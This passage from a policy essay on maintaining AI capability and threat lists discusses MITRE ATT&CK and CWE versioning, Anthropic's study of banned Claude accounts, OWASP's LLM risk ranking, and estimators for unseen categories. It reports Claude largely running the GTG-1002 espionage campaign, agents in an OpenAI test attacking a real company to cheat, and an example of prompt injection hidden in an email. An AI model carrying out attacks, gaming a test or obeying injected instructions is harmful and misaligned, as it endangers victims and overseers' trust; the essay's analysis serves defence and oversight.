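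AI testers face the same problem when they replace a benchmark or change its scoring. If a model passes the tests for an entry in October after an earlier version failed in April, readers need to know whether the tests changed in between.

### CWE 5.0 and its parallel release

MITRE took more care to protect existing users when it released CWE 5.0 on 28 October 2026. It made major changes to 1,179 of the list's 1,477 entries, compared with 128 in the April release. MITRE does not give separate counts for changes of format and changes of meaning, so the total shows how many entries users may need to check but not how many definitions changed.

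Many of the announced changes concern format. MITRE renamed "categories" to "groupings" because people confused them with CWE's classes, so a program that searches the data for the word "Category" will no longer find it. MITRE also added a field for each entry's dimensions and a way to state on which dimension two related entries differ. A capability list could use this feature to show, for example, that the invented entries CAP-0011 and CAP-0012, which both describe network intrusion, differ mainly in how much a person directs the attack. Another new label, "Overlaps", marks the uncommon cases where entries partly overlap.

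MITRE announced the changes on 3 September, almost eight weeks before it released CWE 5.0, and published a draft of the new format with sample data so that users could test their software. On the same day as CWE 5.0, it also released CWE 4.21 for users of the old format. Some of the new information appears in 4.21 only as notes, but existing programs can keep running while their owners adapt them.

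MITRE has to maintain both parallel versions, and two companies can each cite an up-to-date CWE under different version numbers. A capability list should still allow parallel versions for a limited period, perhaps a year, because regulators and developers can't all change their systems on the same day.

### Rules for changing an entry

A steward should never reuse an identifier for a different meaning. If the steward narrows, widens or splits an entry so much that an old case might now be classified differently, it should retire the identifier and issue a new one. Under this rule, MITRE would have retired TA0005 and given new identifiers to both Stealth and Defense Impairment. Small corrections don't need a new identifier, but the entry should still show that it has changed. ATT&CK gives each technique its own version number, so users can check whether a technique has changed without reading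 the full release notes.

The steward should also distinguish entries it has replaced from those it has dropped. MITRE calls a replaced entry "revoked" and names its successor. For example, in version 19 it revoked the industrial-systems technique Hardcoded Credentials and replaced it with a sub-technique of the same name under Insecure Credentials. A "deprecated" entry is no longer in use and has no successor. Anyone with old records under a revoked number can therefore find the entry that replaced it, while records under a deprecated number need to stay where they are.

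Neither kind of entry should be deleted from the data, because a steward may want to restore it. In version 20, MITRE restored a technique for delivering malicious mobile apps that had last appeared in version 11, more than three years earlier. A year before version 20, it reinstated another mobile technique, the abuse of accessibility features, which it had deprecated in version 7, according to Cybersecurity Help's *MITRE releases ATT&CK V18 with major updates*. The steward can restore an entry's old number along with its definition, which makes earlier cases useful again.

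Each release needs a change log that both people and software can read, like ATT&CK's, and a crosswalk that shows how each old entry relates to the new ones. The table gives an invented example for a capability list.

| Old entry | New entry | Change | What happens to old cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAP-0009 | CAP-0009 | Wording corrected, same meaning | They stay where they are |
| CAP-0020 and CAP-0021 | CAP-0032 | Merged | Software can move them all |
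| CAP-0015 | CAP-0031 | Widened | Software can move them, but reviewers should recheck cases that failed the old definition |
| CAP-0012 | CAP-0033 and CAP-0034 | Split | Reviewers have to examine each case |
| CAP-0007 | None | Deprecated | They stay under the old number |

Split categories take the most work because a crosswalk can only list the new categories an old entry might belong to. Elastic tells users to decide for each remaining Defense Evasion rule whether the behaviour avoids detection or disables a defence, which no program can determine from the old label alone.

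If there are too many old cases to examine, the steward can recode a random sample. Suppose it has 2,000 cases under CAP-0012 and reviewers examine 200 of them, assigning 120 to CAP-0033 and 80 to CAP-0034. The best estimate is that 60% of all the old cases belong under CAP-0033. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.07

or about seven percentage points. The true number of CAP-0033 cases is therefore probably between about 1,060 and 1,340. To draw a trend line, the steward would need a separate sample for each year, because the mix may have changed over time. Recoded cases should keep their old code beside the new one, so that others can check the work or reverse a merger.

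Recoding AI test results can be harder than recoding security alerts. A model that passed an old test may never have attempted the part that a new definition requires. The steward can sometimes check this in a full transcript of the test. Otherwise someone has to run the model again, and its developer may have withdrawn it. A steward should store transcripts and ask developers to keep withdrawn models available for testing.

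Anyone who cites an entry should name the release, as in "CAP-0012, release 3". This matters most where a law refers to a fixed release, but journalists' charts and developers' safety reports should include the release number too.

### Users fall behind the current release

People may not use a new release after it is published. Bergeron and Robbins (2025), in *Get in Sync with ATT&CK and CTID*, note that tools built on ATT&CK are usually tied to the version that was current when someone developed them. To help, their employer, MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, offers one program that compares any two versions of ATT&CK and another that checks a user's own mappings and flags those that a new version affects.

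The centre made one of its widely used mappings for ATT&CK version 16.1. It matches ATT&CK techniques to the security controls in SP 800-53, a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Open Security Architecture's *MITRE ATT&CK and SP 800-53* carries the mapping forward to version 20 using MITRE's records of which techniques replaced which, but 144 of that version's 706 techniques and sub-techniques, about 20%, are still missing. A company that relied on the mapping alone would have no guidance on those techniques.

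The replacement records kept the rest of the mapping usable, which is a practical reason for stewards to name the successor whenever they revoke an entry.

Only some users will update automatically. Elastic updates the rules it supplies, but customers who write their own must change them by hand. With AI, the leading developers would probably adopt a new release within weeks, while a small regulator or a company that buys AI products might take a year. That year, added to the nine-month delay on the half-yearly schedule, would put them 21 months behind, and a quantity that doubles every four months grows 38-fold in that time. More frequent releases won't help these users if they respond by skipping every other one.

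### A schedule for AI capabilities

The steward of a capability list should publish two regular releases a year, on dates announced well in advance, and add provisional entries in between. A six-month interval avoids the worst delays in the calculation and gives most users time to keep up. ATT&CK's record since 2020 shows that a steward with paid staff can maintain this pace, even while expanding into new subjects such as attackers' use of AI.

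The steward should publish a provisional entry within about 30 days of receiving credible evidence that a serious capability is missing from the list. The entry would have a permanent identifier, so testers could file results under it immediately, and a clear label to show that its definition might change. At the next regular release, the steward would confirm the entry, replace it or deprecate it. If it needed more evidence, it could extend the provisional period once, giving its reasons. Without such a limit, provisional entries could pile up and nobody would know which to take seriously.

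If evidence took six months to surface and the steward needed one more to publish it, the total delay would be seven months instead of nine, and the growth factor would fall from 4.8 to 3.4. If developers also reported new capabilities within two months, the delay would fall to three months and the factor to 1.7. Faster reporting would therefore shorten the delay more than faster publication would, which is another reason for the steward to negotiate access to developers' results.

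The steward can add evidence or change a grade at any time, as long as it records the date, because neither affects what the entry means. Changes to the definition of a confirmed entry should wait for the regular release in April or October. Entries should be split or merged less often, perhaps once every two years. The steward should publish a draft of these changes at least eight weeks ahead and keep a parallel version in the old structure for a year afterwards.

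The strongest objection to this plan is that constant change prevents comparison over time. An overseer who wants to know whether models have become more dangerous over two years needs the same definitions and tests at the start and the end. In that time, the plan would have produced four regular releases and perhaps a dozen provisional entries. Developers could fairly complain that the list keeps changing, and some might choose to report against whichever release made their model look safest. Glas's argument for a stable list applies here too.

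Adding an entry doesn't change the record for existing entries, but it makes totals from different versions misleading to compare. Suppose a model meets 12 of 40 entries in April, or 30%, and its successor meets 15 of 60 in October, or 25%. The share has fallen only because the list has grown. If the successor meets 14 of the original 40 entries, its comparable share is 35%, up from 30%. The steward should publish this like-for-like figure with each release, though it would still give minor and catastrophic capabilities equal weight.

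The steward could also choose about ten important entries and keep their definitions, tests and pass marks unchanged for five years. These tests would slowly become less useful as every leading model came to pass them, or as the questions leaked into training data. Before replacing a test, testers should run the old and new versions on the same models for at least one release, to measure how much of any change in the results comes from the change of test. Where the older models are no longer available, the steward should show a break in the trend line.

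## Why lists miss new kinds of danger

A steward can publish on schedule, keep every release comparable and still leave out an important danger. Two pieces of work from 2026 help explain how. Anthropic classified a year of AI-assisted hacking by ATT&CK technique and found no identifier for the behaviour it considered most dangerous. When OWASP compared practitioners' votes with thousands of recorded incidents for its language-model list, the two differed widely on some risks.

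### A year of banned accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned from Claude for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. For each account, they summarised what the user had done, extracted the actions from the summary and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. All 13,873 resulting observations fitted somewhere in ATT&CK, and together they covered all 14 of that version's tactics and 482 techniques and sub-techniques.

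Most of these users wanted help preparing an attack. Claude helped 560 of them, about two thirds, develop malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means going from one machine to another inside a network after breaking in. Those 54 averaged 56.4 on Anthropic's 100-point risk scale, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and lateral movement was the best predictor of a high score of any technique.

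Anthropic found no identifier for an AI agent that runs an attack from end to end and decides each next step itself. The clearest example is the espionage campaign by a group Anthropic calls GTG-1002, which the company disrupted in 2025. The group tried to get into about 30 organisations, and Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large Scale AI Orchestrated Cyberattack*. Analysts could file the scanning, the stolen passwords and the copied data under existing techniques, but they had no category for a model that linked these steps together and, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), needed human input only at a few key moments.

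### How Anthropic scores risk

Anthropic's AI Risk Enablement Score adds together ratings of how threatening the user is, how much the model contributed to the requested harm, and the observed or potential impact, although security analysts traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact.

Multiplying makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack that lacks one ingredient will fail, so its risk should be zero. Guru and colleagues wanted to know which cases deserve defenders' attention, and they give two examples that multiplication would hide. In one, an inexperienced user with no bad intentions accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself. In the other, a criminal has built working malware but has no known victim yet. The table shows scores from 0 to 10 on each part for both cases and for an ordinary petty criminal. The scores are invented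 and do not reflect Anthropic's weights.

| Case | Threat | Model's contribution | Impact | Multiplied | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice who builds a self-spreading exploit by accident | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 18 |
| Criminal with working malware and no known victim | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Petty criminal who gets a little help and does a little damage | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 | 9 |

The petty criminal ranks first under multiplication but last under addition. Guru and colleagues acknowledge the drawback of adding, which is that a high score no longer means an attack is likely to succeed.

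The number of techniques a user used was a poor guide to this score. The correlation was 0.27, which means that differences in the number of techniques account for only about 7% of the variation in scores. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk users used about as many, and several low-risk users used more.

Skill also made little difference to the number of techniques used. The least skilled users averaged about 16 and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic attributes this to the model's help, since it can carry out technical steps that its user doesn't understand. A security team that ranked these accounts by number of techniques, as many teams would have done before AI, could easily have put GTG-1002 in the middle of its list.

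### Weaknesses in the study

The perfect match between the observations and ATT&CK is almost no evidence of how complete ATT&CK is. Guru and colleagues chose the 832 accounts from a larger number of banned ones because these had enough detail to map. They then looked for tactics, techniques and procedures in the summaries, so an action that resembled nothing in ATT&CK was unlikely to be recorded as an observation. The missing identifier is a sounder finding because it doesn't depend on which accounts Anthropic chose, and anyone can check version 18 for it.

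The choice of accounts may also have weakened the correlation, because the study included only users Anthropic had already judged malicious. The number of techniques might be a better warning sign in a sample that included ordinary customers and security professionals. That number also partly reflects how much activity Anthropic saw, since longer conversations leave more actions to map.

A more serious problem is that Anthropic designed the score. The model's contribution is one part of it, so an attack that a model runs almost alone will score highly whichever techniques it uses. GTG-1002's perfect score therefore results partly from how Anthropic defined risk. Guru and colleagues checked whether technical skill, which is also part of the score, explained the results. When they removed it, the six highest-scoring accounts stayed in the same order and the full ranking hardly changed (a rank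 correlation of 0.96). Removing the model's contribution would be a harder test. The best test would compare the number of techniques with the damage victims suffered, because that damage doesn't depend on Anthropic's definition of risk.

The study's most alarming trend is that the share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise, but they also saw more users asking for help inside networks those users had already entered.

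The study was slightly out of date when it appeared on 3 June 2026, because MITRE had released version 19 of ATT&CK five weeks earlier.

### What versions 19 and 20 added

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Techniques : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* defines two new techniques in version 19 that deal directly with attackers' use of AI. Query Public AI Services (T1682) covers asking a chatbot or similar service about a target, for example to find out who works there and which technologies it uses. Generate Content (T1683) covers making material to deceive people, with one sub-technique for writing and another for audio, images and video. Writing a phishing email by hand also falls under T1683, so the identifier alone doesn't show that AI was involved. Another addition, Social Engineering (T1684), mentions AI-enabled voice calls as one of several methods.

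The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Campaigns : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* shows that MITRE also added GTG-1002's operation to version 19. MITRE named it the Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign. The campaign was therefore in ATT&CK before Anthropic published its study, but the behaviour that made it unusual still had no identifier. In August 2026 MITRE's entry listed 26 techniques and sub-techniques. One covers obtaining access to an AI tool, and T1683 covers the reports Claude wrote about the attack. The rest are familiar actions such as scanning for vulnerabilities, creating a hidden account and searching databases. MITRE explains in its summary that AI agents carried out the operations "with minimal human involvement", but anyone searching ATT&CK by identifier would miss that.

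MITRE's entry and Anthropic's study also differ on what the group did. Guru and colleagues counted 30 techniques. They mention logging in to other machines remotely, exploiting remote services and archiving the stolen data, none of which is in MITRE's table. MITRE's summary mentions lateral movement, but none of the table's 26 rows covers it. This is probably because MITRE worked from Anthropic's public reports, while Anthropic had its own records. A steward may have the right identifier and still not use it because the company with the evidence hasn't released enough detail.

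By MITRE's counts, version 20 of ATT&CK added a net five techniques and four sub-techniques for business networks. *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* (Rees), on the training site Skillthropic, marks nine additions. They include Direct Prompt Injection (T1699), Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698) and Anti-Automation Evasion (T1696), which comes under the tactic Stealth. A Japanese security news report, *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), also mentions data theft by AI agents and the theft of app-specific passwords, which attackers use to get around multi-factor authentication.

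These five techniques match the net increase of five, so version 20 probably has no other new technique for an agent that runs a whole attack. Data theft by AI agents comes closest, but it covers only one stage. The prompt injection entries cover attacks on AI rather than attacks by AI. MITRE also added the AI-assisted breach in Mexico as a campaign. ATT&CK now covers much more AI activity than it did in version 18, but the gap that Anthropic identified appears to remain.

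MITRE may have good reasons to leave it open. ATT&CK helps defenders recognise what an attacker is doing, and a network scan looks much the same whether a person or a model started it. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) covered research released around the Black Hat security conference in August, which found that AI was making attacks faster and more numerous but not replacing existing methods. Brian Donohue of the security company Red Canary goes further in a talk abstract in MITRE's *ATT&CKcon 6.0*, arguing that attackers have relied on the same small set of techniques for years, and that new technology and shifts in what defenders can see create an illusion of change.

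Donohue may well be right about techniques, but a list of techniques leaves out how fast an attack can go, how many targets it can reach and how little skill it requires. If a model lets one criminal attack 30 companies in a week, work that used to take a team several months, the danger has grown even if every step is old. Guru and colleagues propose that MITRE add categories that cut across the existing techniques to describe this kind of autonomy, and Anthropic is discussing the idea with MITRE.

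### Votes and incidents at OWASP

OWASP instead bases its list for language-model applications on a vote by practitioners, and for the August 2026 edition it also checked the votes against incidents for the first time. According to the security company Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public databases, and 6,639 of them (86%) had enough detail to classify. The vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter, because OWASP did not want one year of data to outweigh the judgment of hundreds of practitioners.

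The votes and the incident data were consistent on the disclosure of sensitive information, which stayed in second place. Both also supported moving excessive agency, where an application gives a model more power to act than it should have, from sixth place to third. But they differed sharply on two other risks. Practitioners voted prompt injection first, for the third year in a row according to Infosecurity Magazine, while the incident data alone would have left it out of the top ten. Misinformation, which rose from ninth place to seventh, was near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident data.

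The final order depends heavily on the weights. Suppose, hypothetically, that prompt injection scores 10 in the vote and 0 in the incidents, while misinformation scores 2 and 9. With OWASP's weights of 0.75 for the vote and 0.25 for the incidents, prompt injection gets 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 points and misinformation gets 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 9 = 3.75. With equal weights, prompt injection would get 5 and misinformation 5.5, reversing the order. A reader who sees only the published ranks can't tell that the top risk got all its points from the vote.

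A large number of incidents doesn't mean that a risk is severe, either. Invicti describes a coding assistant that reports a critical flaw that doesn't exist, and an engineer wastes three hours looking for it. A count of incidents would give a thousand such cases more weight than one successful attack on a hospital, although most people would consider the attack worse. Relying on such a count would be a serious mistake for a list of severe dangers.

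### Does good defence hide the incidents?

OWASP attributes the low number of prompt injection incidents to a "defense effect", meaning that developers know about the problem and work hard to prevent it, so few successful attacks reach the public databases. Advait Patel, who created another OWASP project, gives the same explanation in an article by ReversingLabs. He adds that votes reflect what practitioners worry about, while incidents show what has caused harm.

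It is plausible that there are few incidents because the defences are working. Few people die of a disease that nearly everyone is vaccinated against, and that is no reason to stop vaccinating. But the same argument could protect any entry from contrary evidence, because many incidents would be taken to show that the risk is real and few would be taken to show that the defences work. OWASP needs some result that would count against its view.

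At least two other explanations are possible. Attackers may rarely use prompt injection because easier methods exist, or the attacks may succeed but not be labeled as prompt injection in the data. For example, if an attacker hides instructions in an email and the victim's AI assistant forwards private files, an analyst might reasonably classify the case as disclosure of sensitive information. The table shows how one could tell the explanations apart.

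| What to check | If defences work | If attackers rarely try | If the data miss the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts in companies' private logs | Many, nearly all blocked | Few | Many, including successes that nobody published |
| Testers' attacks on defended applications | Mostly fail | May succeed | Often succeed |
| Incidents at companies with weak defences | Far more than at others | Few everywhere | Few on record anywhere |
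| Causes of known data leaks | Few began with prompt injection | Few began with prompt injection | Many began with prompt injection |

OWASP would be wrong that defences are keeping incident numbers down if companies' logs contained few attempts, or if testers could easily get through those defences. Re-examining a few hundred of the 6,639 classified incidents would be an easy first step because it needs no cooperation from companies.

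Invicti describes attacks hidden in images, audio and video as increasingly practical and mostly undefended against. If defence is the main reason for the low numbers, these attacks should make up a growing share of incidents over the next few years. If they also stay rare, it becomes more likely that attackers aren't interested or that nobody is recording what they do.

The same question will come up with biological weapons. If nobody has used a model to make one, the developers' safeguards may be working, the laboratory work may still be too hard, or nobody capable may have tried. An overseer who credits the safeguards could be badly wrong about what would happen if they failed. Testers have an advantage over OWASP here because they can switch off the safeguards and measure what the model can do.

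### Evidence that arrives after the attack

The two cases suggest four general reasons why lists miss new dangers. The simplest is that lists rely on evidence from the past. GTG-1002 carried out its campaign in September 2025, Anthropic made it public in November, and MITRE added it in April 2026. This took seven months even though the developer noticed the attack and chose to report it. OWASP's incident data have the same limitation, which the vote partly offsets.

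A capability list could avoid much of this delay, because developers can test a model before they release it. Anthropic, for example, studies the offensive cyber skills of its most capable model through Project Glasswing before releasing it widely. ATT&CK's admission rule would exclude these results, but a list with graded evidence could include them immediately.

Testing still depends partly on the past, because people design tests for the dangers they already have in mind. OpenAI's test that led to the Hugging Face break-in was designed to measure how well the models could hack, not whether they would attack a real company to cheat.

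### New cases in old entries

Analysts who have to file a case will usually find an entry that fits well enough. Anthropic filed all 13,873 observations, and MITRE split an almost autonomous attack into 26 mostly ordinary techniques. Each decision may have been correct, but the resulting table has no gap to show that it omits the most important fact, which is that the attack was almost autonomous.

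OWASP's list may have the same problem. All ten entries in the 2026 edition come from entries in the previous one, although language-model applications had changed a great deal in the meantime. OWASP widened several existing entries rather than adding new ones. Prompt injection now includes attacks that persist in a model's memory, and System Prompt Leakage became Hidden Context Exposure, which covers anything the application shows the model but not the user. Perhaps no new kind of risk had appeared, or perhaps OWASP had put the newest ones in its separate list for AI agents. But analysts who sort incidents under existing headings are unlikely to notice when a new one is needed.

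The 1,075 incidents that OWASP left unclassified because they lacked detail, 14% of the total, may matter more. Most are probably poor reports of familiar problems. But people tend to describe unfamiliar events badly because they don't yet have words for them, so new kinds of failure could be more common in this group than in the rest.

A capability list would share this weakness, and testing before release could make it worse, because a test usually scores only the list entry it was written for. Suppose testers ask a model to break into a network, and it gets in by persuading a member of staff to reveal a password. The testers record a pass for network intrusion if the test accepts any method, or a failure if it accepts only technical attacks. Either way, the results don't show that the model can manipulate people, unless someone reads the transcript for abilities the test wasn't designed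 to measure.

### Parts without combinations

ATT&CK lists the steps of an attack separately, since listing their combinations would be impractical. Its 227 techniques for business networks can form 25,651 pairs and more than 1.9 million groups of three. Most of these combinations are uninteresting, and no steward could review them all.

But a model's ability to combine steps can improve much faster than its ability to do any one of them. Imagine an attack with ten stages, all of which must succeed. If the model succeeds at each stage 90% of the time, and the stages are independent, it completes the whole attack with a probability of

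0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

or 35%. If its success rate at each stage rises to 99%, it completes the attack about 90% of the time. On a list of separate stages, an overseer would see ten small improvements from an already high level. In practice, the model would have gone from usually failing to usually succeeding. Real stages aren't independent, and a good agent can recover from a mistake and try another route. This ability to recover could make the whole attack more likely to succeed even if the model got no better at any single stage.

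A capability list made up only of skills and tasks would have the same blind spot. Testing can help more here than with the other causes, because a tester can give the model a whole attack to carry out and see how far it gets. The sample entry CAP-0012 specifies this kind of test. But such tests are expensive, and someone still has to choose which combinations to try. The hardest combinations to foresee are probably those that cross categories. If a developer's cyber team and biology team work separately, neither may think to test whether a model could break into a laboratory's network and use what it finds there to get a dangerous sample.

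### Gaps in the data

List maintainers can only study the data that somebody collects. In Guru and colleagues' data on how people used Claude, lateral movement made up just 0.7% of observations, and several other steps common in real attacks, such as manipulating cloud infrastructure, were also uncommon. Attackers may not need AI for these steps, or they may use other tools, including AI models that they run on their own computers, where no developer can see what they do. The study can't distinguish between these possibilities.

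OWASP's sources have a different bias. Vulnerability databases were set up to record flaws in software, and a company that finds a prompt injection in its own service can fix it without telling anyone. A chatbot's wrong answers, however, are often visible to the person who receives them. This may partly explain why misinformation ranked so high in the incident data and prompt injection so low.

Testing before release fills some of these gaps. A tester with access to a model can measure skills that no criminal has used yet, or that criminals use only where nobody is watching. But developers control that access, and testers tend to study one model at a time. An attacker could use one company's model to write the malware, a second to choose the victims, and a third, running on a private computer, to carry out the break-in. Each developer would see at most one part of the attack, and might correctly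 file that part under an existing entry.

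## Looking for missing categories

Analysts can file every case correctly and still overlook a new danger, so a steward has to search for gaps deliberately. The steward can reserve places for dangers that don't yet appear in the data, count the cases that fit existing categories badly, estimate how many categories nobody has seen, and compare old lists with later events. It can also add a catch-all clause that covers unlisted dangers of a stated kind.

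### Places kept for judgement

OWASP fills two of the ten places on its list of web security risks from a survey, because its data mostly cover flaws that companies can already test for automatically. Kapernikov reports that 221 practitioners answered the survey for the 2025 edition. They chose Software Supply Chain Failures, now ranked third, and Security Logging and Alerting Failures, ranked ninth, according to Invicti's *OWASP Top 10*.

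Supply chain failures are attacks or flaws that reach a program through the outside software and tools it depends on. They appear less often in OWASP's data than any other category on the list, but the known flaws of this kind have the highest average scores for how easily attackers can exploit them and how much damage they do. OWASP attributes the low count to the difficulty of testing and hopes that testing will improve. If better tests show that supply chain failures are common, the practitioners were right.

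Logging failures are harder to check this way. A tester attacking a website can see whether the attack worked, but usually can't see whether anyone inside the company received an alert. OWASP expects its data to always underrepresent the category. Checking it would require other evidence, such as investigations showing how often companies missed a break-in because they received no alert. Without some check of this kind, a category could keep its reserved place indefinitely just because many people worry about it.

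Because a capability list has no fixed length, its steward should reserve part of the testing budget, rather than places on the list, for dangers that experts nominate without much data. A steward that pays for 20 tests a year could keep four for these nominations. Experts should state what result would confirm or weaken each nomination, and it should lapse after two years unless someone renews it with new evidence. The method is working if later tests or incidents confirm some of the nominations. If they confirm all of them, the experts are probably nominating only dangers they are already confident about.

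The voters should include people from outside AI, such as virologists and bank fraud investigators, because specialists who read the same research tend to worry about the same things. Even a varied group will miss dangers that none of its members has imagined.

### Counting the cases that don't fit

Cases that nobody can classify may be the first sign of a missing category. Software security has many such cases. *Unveiling Hidden Links Between Unseen Security Entities* (2024) found that 25.39% of the records in the US National Vulnerability Database and 42.33% of those in the database of the software company Red Hat had no CWE type. Among records that had a type in both databases, 44.3% had different ones.

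MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) reports that publishers supplied a type for 67% of the 39,080 records in its latest dataset, up from 53% the year before. Other analysts later added types to some of the remaining third.

Most of these gaps are weak evidence about whether CWE is complete. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) explains two labels that the NVD has used for records without an ordinary type. "NVD-CWE-noinfo" means the record has too little information, while "NVD-CWE-Other" means the flaw matches nothing in the simplified set of 130 weaknesses that NVD analysts normally use. Only the second label suggests that a category is missing, and the full CWE list may already have one that fits.

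A blank may also just mean that nobody has looked at the record, so a steward that tracked only blank fields could mistake a staffing problem for a surge in new dangers. Risk Based Prioritization's *CWE Counts* shows that the two special labels became much less common in recent years, while records with no CWE at all rose sharply in 2024. In April 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the NVD, stopped routinely adding its own severity scores and product data to lower-priority records (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It also moved most unprocessed records from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category (The Hacker News, *NIST Limits CVE Enrichment*, 2026).

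Poor fits are harder to count because the field has been filled in. Nong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?*, used AI models to compare the labels of 15,556 flaws in open-source software with the code and its repairs:

| Result | Share of flaws |
|---|---|
| The label matches the tool's choice exactly | 49.70% |
| The label overlaps with the tool's choice, and both are defensible | 25.01% |
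| The label is a defensible alternative | 6.36% |
| The evidence contradicts the label | 3.63% |
| The label is right and the tool is wrong | 15.30% |

The low rate of exact matches makes the labels look worse than they are. The tool could choose only among the 842 entries that MITRE allows for direct use, so it could never exactly match a broad, discouraged label. But over 16% of the labels were discouraged or prohibited, which is itself a problem because users have to read the code or the advisory to learn what went wrong.

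In one case, a program's encryption needed unique numbers, but the program picked them at random, so a number could repeat and help an attacker recover a secret key. The NVD labeled this "Exposure of Sensitive Information", which describes the result. The entry CWE-323 is more useful because it describes the mistake. When analysts classify by result, different causes can look like the same familiar problem, and an unfamiliar cause can go unnoticed.

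Nong and colleagues manually checked the 564 labels that their tool flagged as contradicting the evidence, and confirmed that 434 were wrong. But their audit can't find a missing category, because the tool always has to choose an existing entry.

Forced choices can hide dangerous weaknesses, as MITRE found when it changed how it calculates its yearly list of the 25 most dangerous. Until 2025, it replaced each label with the nearest broader entry in the simplified set of 130, and dropped labels that had no broader entry there. When it began using the original labels, four weaknesses that the old method had kept out of the ranking entered the top 25.

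A capability list should therefore let reviewers give one of four answers for each case:

- It fits an entry well.
- It fits an entry, but the entry leaves out something important.
- It fits no entry.
- There is too little information to decide.

The steward should publish all four totals and set in advance the level at which it must hold a review. Suppose it receives 300 usable cases a quarter, and normally nine of them (3%) fit badly or not at all. If it sets the level at 15 such cases (5%), chance alone would cause a review in only about 4% of quarters.

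When ordinary cases are numerous, a new danger may barely change the percentage of cases that fit no category. Three similar cases of this kind within a year, or a single severe one, should therefore also trigger a review. Cases with too little information to classify need a separate limit, because the remedy for them is better reporting.

The steward can test its reviewers by mixing in a few invented cases that fit no entry. Reviewers who force these into existing entries are probably doing the same with real cases. A steward should therefore worry more about a count of zero misfits, as in Anthropic's study of banned accounts, than about a count of nine. If the method works, some reviews will lead to new or clearer entries, and similar cases will then no longer be misfits.

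Reviewing takes much more work than counting. For the 2025 ranking, MITRE flagged 9,468 records, 24% of its dataset, because their labels were too broad or disagreed with keywords in the description. It asked the 281 organisations that had published these records to check the labels, but got answers for only 26% of them. A steward with a small staff may have to review only the severe cases and a random sample of the rest.

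Finding missing categories also requires developers to record incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to systematically log cases where agents act against their developers' or users' intentions, and to investigate the most serious ones in depth. METR had already documented dozens of such cases.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

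Ecologists have a similar problem when they use a small sample to estimate how many species live on an island. Almost any sample would include the common species, so the rare ones are a better guide to what was missed. If many species turned up only once, others probably didn't turn up at all.

The Chao1 estimator turns this into a number:

estimated total = categories seen + f₁² / (2 × f₂)

Here f₁ is the number of categories that appeared exactly once, and f₂ is the number that appeared exactly twice. Suppose a steward has 300 cases in 40 categories, of which 12 appeared once and six appeared twice. The estimate is

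40 + 12² / (2 × 6) = 52

so about 12 categories are missing.

The formula comes from a simple model in which cases are independent and every category appears λ times on average. The number of categories seen once should then be λ times the number never seen, and the number seen twice should be λ/2 times the number seen once. In the example, 12 categories were seen once and 6 twice, so λ is 1 and the number never seen should also be 12.

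The model doesn't describe all 40 categories, since some are much more common than others, so the formula uses only the rare ones. Uneven frequencies usually mean that more categories are missing than the formula estimates, so *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* treats Chao1 as a lower bound. Schmitz and Rahmann (2025) likewise found in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* that simple methods of this kind tend to underestimate when the sample is small and the population varied.

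A related formula, the Good-Turing estimate, gives the chance that the next case will belong to a category nobody has seen:

f₁ / number of cases = 12 / 300 = 4%

To see why, suppose that one of the 300 cases, picked at random, had arrived last. In 12 of the 300 cases, it would have been the first of its kind.

Both estimates are sensitive to filing errors. Schmitz and Rahmann warn that in genetic studies, species that appear only once often result from sequencing errors. Misfiled examples can likewise create false categories that appear only once. If four of the 12 categories seen once were misfiled examples of common ones, the steward would have 36 categories, with eight seen once and six seen twice. Chao1 would then give 36 + 64/12, or about 41, so the estimated number of missing categories would fall from 12 to about five.

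The steward also has to count related events as one case. The hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of a single incident, and counting them separately would make the list look far more complete than it is.

A more fundamental problem is that both formulas assume a fixed set of categories. AI models gain new abilities all the time, whereas an ecologist can reasonably assume that no new species of butterfly will evolve before the next visit. If 52 categories existed in June and new models added ten by December, Chao1 would still give 52, because the June cases contain no trace of abilities that didn't exist yet. The 4% estimate would be too low for the same reason, and collecting more cases from before June wouldn't help.

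A steward can still learn from the failure. If nothing changes, the next 300 cases should add at most about 12 new categories. If they add 25, either new capabilities are appearing or testers have become better at finding them. The estimates are therefore most useful as predictions that the steward publishes and later checks.

For dangers that have not yet caused any incidents, the steward could ask two teams to write lists without consulting each other. If one team names 30 capabilities, the other names 24, and 18 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 24 / 18 = 40. Together the teams named 36, so they probably missed about four. But if both teams have read the same papers, they will miss some of the same capabilities and the estimate will be too low. The companies' existing lists would be a poor choice for this calculation because the companies borrowed from one another.

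### How a 2023 list turned out

An old list can also be read as a forecast. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) named nine dangerous capabilities that developers should test for. Its authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes, so the list is a fair sample of what specialists expected at the time. The scores below are judgments based on events up to late 2026.

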